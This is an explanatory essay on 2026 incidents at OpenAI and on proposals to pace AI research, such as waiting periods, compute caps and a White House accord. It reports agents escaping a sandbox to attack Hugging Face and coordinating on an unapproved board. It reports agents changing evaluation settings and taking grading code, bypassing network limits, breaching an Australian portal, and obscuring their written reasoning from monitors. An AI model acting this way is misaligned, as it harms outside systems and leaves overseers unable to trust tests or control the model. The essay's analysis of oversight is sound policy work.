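In July, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models ran without their usual guardrails because OpenAI expected them to stay in a sandbox, a sealed-off software environment. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

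On 19 July, five agents also built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*.

Nobody at OpenAI intended any of this. Staff had given the agents a test, and METR concluded that the agents were apparently trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored it, rather than to steal the answers. But Pachocki wrote that the agents declined to manipulate people into helping them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

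The interference with evaluations is especially worrying for automated research because a company relies on test results to decide which training methods to keep and which models are safe. If agents changed the settings and nobody noticed, the company could make both decisions on false evidence.

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It has since added detectors that check every token a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. This monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models.

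In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He does not present this as a calculated forecast.

### Unplanned internet access in September

The stronger controls soon failed too. On 20 September, an agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post without using the internet. When its searches failed, it got past the network restrictions and sent a public chatbot 18 requests for help, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

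OpenAI's monitor detected the incident within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. But an automatic stop failed, and staff took about two and a half hours to end the run. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss one of its most serious alerts as false within 30 minutes.

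OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services. When an agent had not found the information it was searching for, OpenAI's staff or systems had sometimes misread the alert and assumed that the agent had failed to get out.

An earlier incident took far longer to discover. On 18 June, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the incident. If research were moving at twice its old pace, it would make almost six months' worth of progress in those 12 weeks.

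Monitoring may also become harder. OpenAI checks for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning models write as they work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports Pachocki's warning that this check is becoming less reliable, because newer models can manipulate their written reasoning or complete complex tasks without writing any down.

### Why incidents do not measure acceleration

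These cases are strong evidence that safeguards were weak, but they are little evidence of how fast AI research is moving. The July agents were taking a test and the September agent was learning to search. None of them was designing a better model, and the same weaknesses could have let them out at a company doing research half as fast.

The number of known incidents also depends on how many agents are running, what they can reach and how hard a company looks for them. OpenAI has notified dozens of organisations about agents that got around security controls or affected their systems in other unwanted ways, and its review of past activity will take months. Anthropic has reported four cases of unauthorised access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. OpenAI's higher count may partly reflect a more thorough search or more agents.

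Faster research could make incidents more common by leaving staff less time to secure each new environment. A company could test this by publishing its rate of incidents per million hours of agent work from before and after its research sped up, using the same monitoring for both periods.

### What the pauses did

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped its leading models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then let each kind of work resume as it became safe. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

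On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its Astra model, which had played no part in the July attack. It then restricted Astra to more secure research environments. OpenAI later reported that, in the week after the restriction, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell 59.2%, while the amount allocated to other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

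These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing power. For every 100 units used originally, their use fell from 25.5 to 10.4 units while other models' use rose from 74.5 to 87.3, so the total fell by only about 2%.

The figures cover only one week of reinforcement learning. Use of Astra had already fallen after the July shutdown, and most of what remained was for testing safety and security improvements. Some of the increase for other models might have happened anyway, though researchers told OpenAI that they had found other uses for computing power they could no longer devote to Astra.

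A limit on one model can therefore contain the danger from that model without slowing the company's research much. OpenAI's restriction was meant to contain Astra, so the shift does not mean it failed. But a government that wanted to slow AI progress could not rely on the same method, because researchers might use the spare chips to test a training method on a weaker model and apply it to the restricted one later. Its limit would have to cover all of a company's advanced AI research or specify where the spare computing power should go.

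The September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and tool use for all of OpenAI's most capable models, so researchers could not switch from one to another. Training resumed on 1 October with a stored copy of the web in place of the live internet, according to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*. OpenAI has not published figures on how it used its computing power during this pause.

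Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It says no incident prompted the delay. In that time it found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*. But research at Anthropic continues, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

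Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's original schedule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that in its October stock market filing, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in that filing would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but Anthropic alone will decide when to end it.

### Public reporting

The proposals for new rules range from publishing more data, which would restrict companies least, to an international pause. Besides AI's share of research, Sarma and colleagues want to know how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs and how much of each model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. The last figure would be the most informative about acceleration and the hardest to produce.

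The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, wants Congress to require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research. Its plan also includes incident reporting, whistleblower protections and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models.

Incident reporting rules have to be clear about which incidents they cover. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that uncertainty about the scope of Europe's rules may be one reason companies report too little. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported the Australian breach to the EU's AI Office.

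Companies can object that detailed reports would help their rivals. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) suggests reporting the most serious risks quickly to the company's home government. This would protect trade secrets better than publication, but the public would have to rely on officials to act.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

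Amodei's September plan began with embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether a company follows its own safety rules, including during training. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to accept embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

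The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, also relies on outside checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, agreed to four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** to monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
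- **An external auditor or evaluator** to assess the controls independently.
- **An independent board committee** to oversee the process.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

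The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that each company can choose its own auditor and testing method. The accord addresses the kind of failure that happened in July but not the pace of research, so a company could meet all four commitments while making its research five times as fast.

Amodei wants mandatory rules of this kind, as in aviation and medicine. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, objects that only the leading companies can afford the lawyers for such rules, so those companies would write rules that keep everyone else out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports Le Pogam's complaint that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about the officials who could shut it down.

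Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at the frontier, which would spare small businesses but not a newcomer about to catch up with the leaders. Lawmakers could reduce the burden on newcomers by funding evaluators through a levy on the largest companies. They could also limit officials' discretion, and Amodei proposes a defined process for any decision to block a model. Mandatory waiting periods less clearly protect incumbents, because they delay the companies with the newest models the most.

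### Security against theft

Slowing down is less useful if a rival can steal the most advanced model. Clymer and colleagues point out that a thief could use a stolen model that does AI research to build stronger systems without first recruiting a skilled workforce. They say that by the time AI can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities, companies should be able to stop well-funded attackers, dishonest employees and the AI systems themselves from taking critical software.

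They also want two safeguards in place by the time AI automates most research. Staff should still thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models, and the company should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computers. The July incident suggests that OpenAI did not fully have the second safeguard in place.

Clymer and colleagues define this point as the moment when losing AI agents would hurt a company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. The median respondent in OpenAI's staff poll would have given up 40% of the team to keep frontier agents for three months, which puts the company close to that point. Clymer and colleagues warned in April 2025 that most of the safeguards would take more than two years to prepare, so a company that started then would finish after April 2027.

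IFP recommends that government agencies agree on security guidelines and test them in a government facility. Better security is useful whether or not research accelerates, and it helps a careful company keep its lead while slowing down.

### Reserving computing power for safety

A company could also commit a minimum share of its computing power to safety research. Anthropic reported a share of about 6% for one week in July. If a company raised its share from 6% to 30%, its safety researchers would have five times as much computing power, and capabilities research would have about 26% less. With Redwood Research's rough weight of 0.45 for computing power, software progress would slow by about 12%.

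The two kinds of research overlap, however. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully improves safety, but it also makes the model a better research assistant. A company facing a 30% target could relabel some of its ordinary research as safety work. To prevent this, outside evaluators would have to review a sample of projects, and the rule would need examples of what counts.

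IFP would tie this kind of shift to thresholds. The government would identify the automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for it. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to safety research, to strengthening society's defences, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a company can move computing power quickly but may not move it to safety unless somebody requires it to.

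### Speed limits

A government could limit speed more directly, either by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research or by making them prove that each more capable model is safe enough. Amodei prefers the second approach. Under his proposal, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds and could block models that exceeded them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei has not proposed specific values for the thresholds.

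Lifland favours limits on computing power. He supports letting the government block dangerous models, but expects disputes over whether a given model is safe enough, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. Anthropic's uncertain verdicts on its Mythos models show that this problem is real.

A cap on computing power is easier to define, but it restricts harmless experiments along with dangerous ones. It would also need to be tightened often. If software efficiency triples every year, a company can do three times as much with the same computing power after a year, so the cap would have to fall by two thirds a year just to keep what the company can do constant.

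Any effective speed limit would delay some benefits, such as medical cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against dangerous AI, but he also wants voluntary slowdowns until the industry has shared safety standards.

IFP replies that a limit on the riskiest research could still allow much faster progress than today, and could free up chips to put existing AI to use. This is convincing for a delay of a few months, which is short compared with the time it takes to test a drug, but less so for the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks may be necessary. Some patients who might have lived would die during a slowdown that long, and its supporters have to argue that the danger justifies those deaths.

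### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes his most specific proposal, which aims to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A new model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it could help improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and the model could do safety research in the meantime. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

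A 60-day wait does not delay the next model by 60 days, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. Let w be the length of the wait and s the number of times faster research would be with the new model than with the old one. If building the next model with the old one would take longer than the wait, then:

delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

| Research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
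|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

A waiting period has the most effect when a new model is a big improvement, which is also when people most need time to study it. These delays add up over successive models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added a 60-day rule to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that it delayed superintelligence by about four months, while a 14-day rule delayed it by 37 days.

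Using the same group's modelling, Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Those estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. But a company might avoid the rule by releasing many small upgrades internally, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. The rule could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the best one that has already completed its wait.

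Amodei had hoped that slowing down would give safety researchers an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months. Their two results suggest that the delay grows more slowly than that, so the wait would probably have to be longer.

Even a short wait could be valuable because people could use it to look for flaws in a new model before the model can pass them on to its successor. The quality of the testing matters more for this purpose than the length of the wait.

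Critics of waiting periods worry that less careful rivals will catch up. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks the leading American companies' models are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that waited alone could lose its lead, but a law would delay all American companies equally. A four-month delay would still use up a third to two thirds of a 6-to-12-month lead over China.

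Amodei's answer, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, is to slow China down as well, through chip controls and protection against model theft. IFP recommends similar measures. These could make a modest American slowdown safer, but they also give China less reason to trust an American offer to slow down together.

### A verified joint pause

If safety requires years of extra time, a pause that fits within the American lead will be too short. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing the lead. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, since it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to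 go further than Lifland. They have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed by IFP's count, asks the American government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. It does not ask for a pause now, and supporters of either plan could accept its position.

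A joint pause would probably have to limit what companies do with their chips rather than what they discover, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect a better training method. A limit on research computing would restrict both the number of AI agents doing research and the experiments they could run. But inspectors would still need to distinguish a million agents doing AI research from a million serving customers, without reading the customers' data or the company's secrets.

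IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop ways of doing this, with hardware for testing them, prize competitions and a fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would also develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without the cooperation of the countries concerned. This work would not commit anybody to a pause. It would take time, so a government that waited for clear proof of acceleration before starting might have no means of verifying an agreement.

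An agreement has little political support so far. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. However, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
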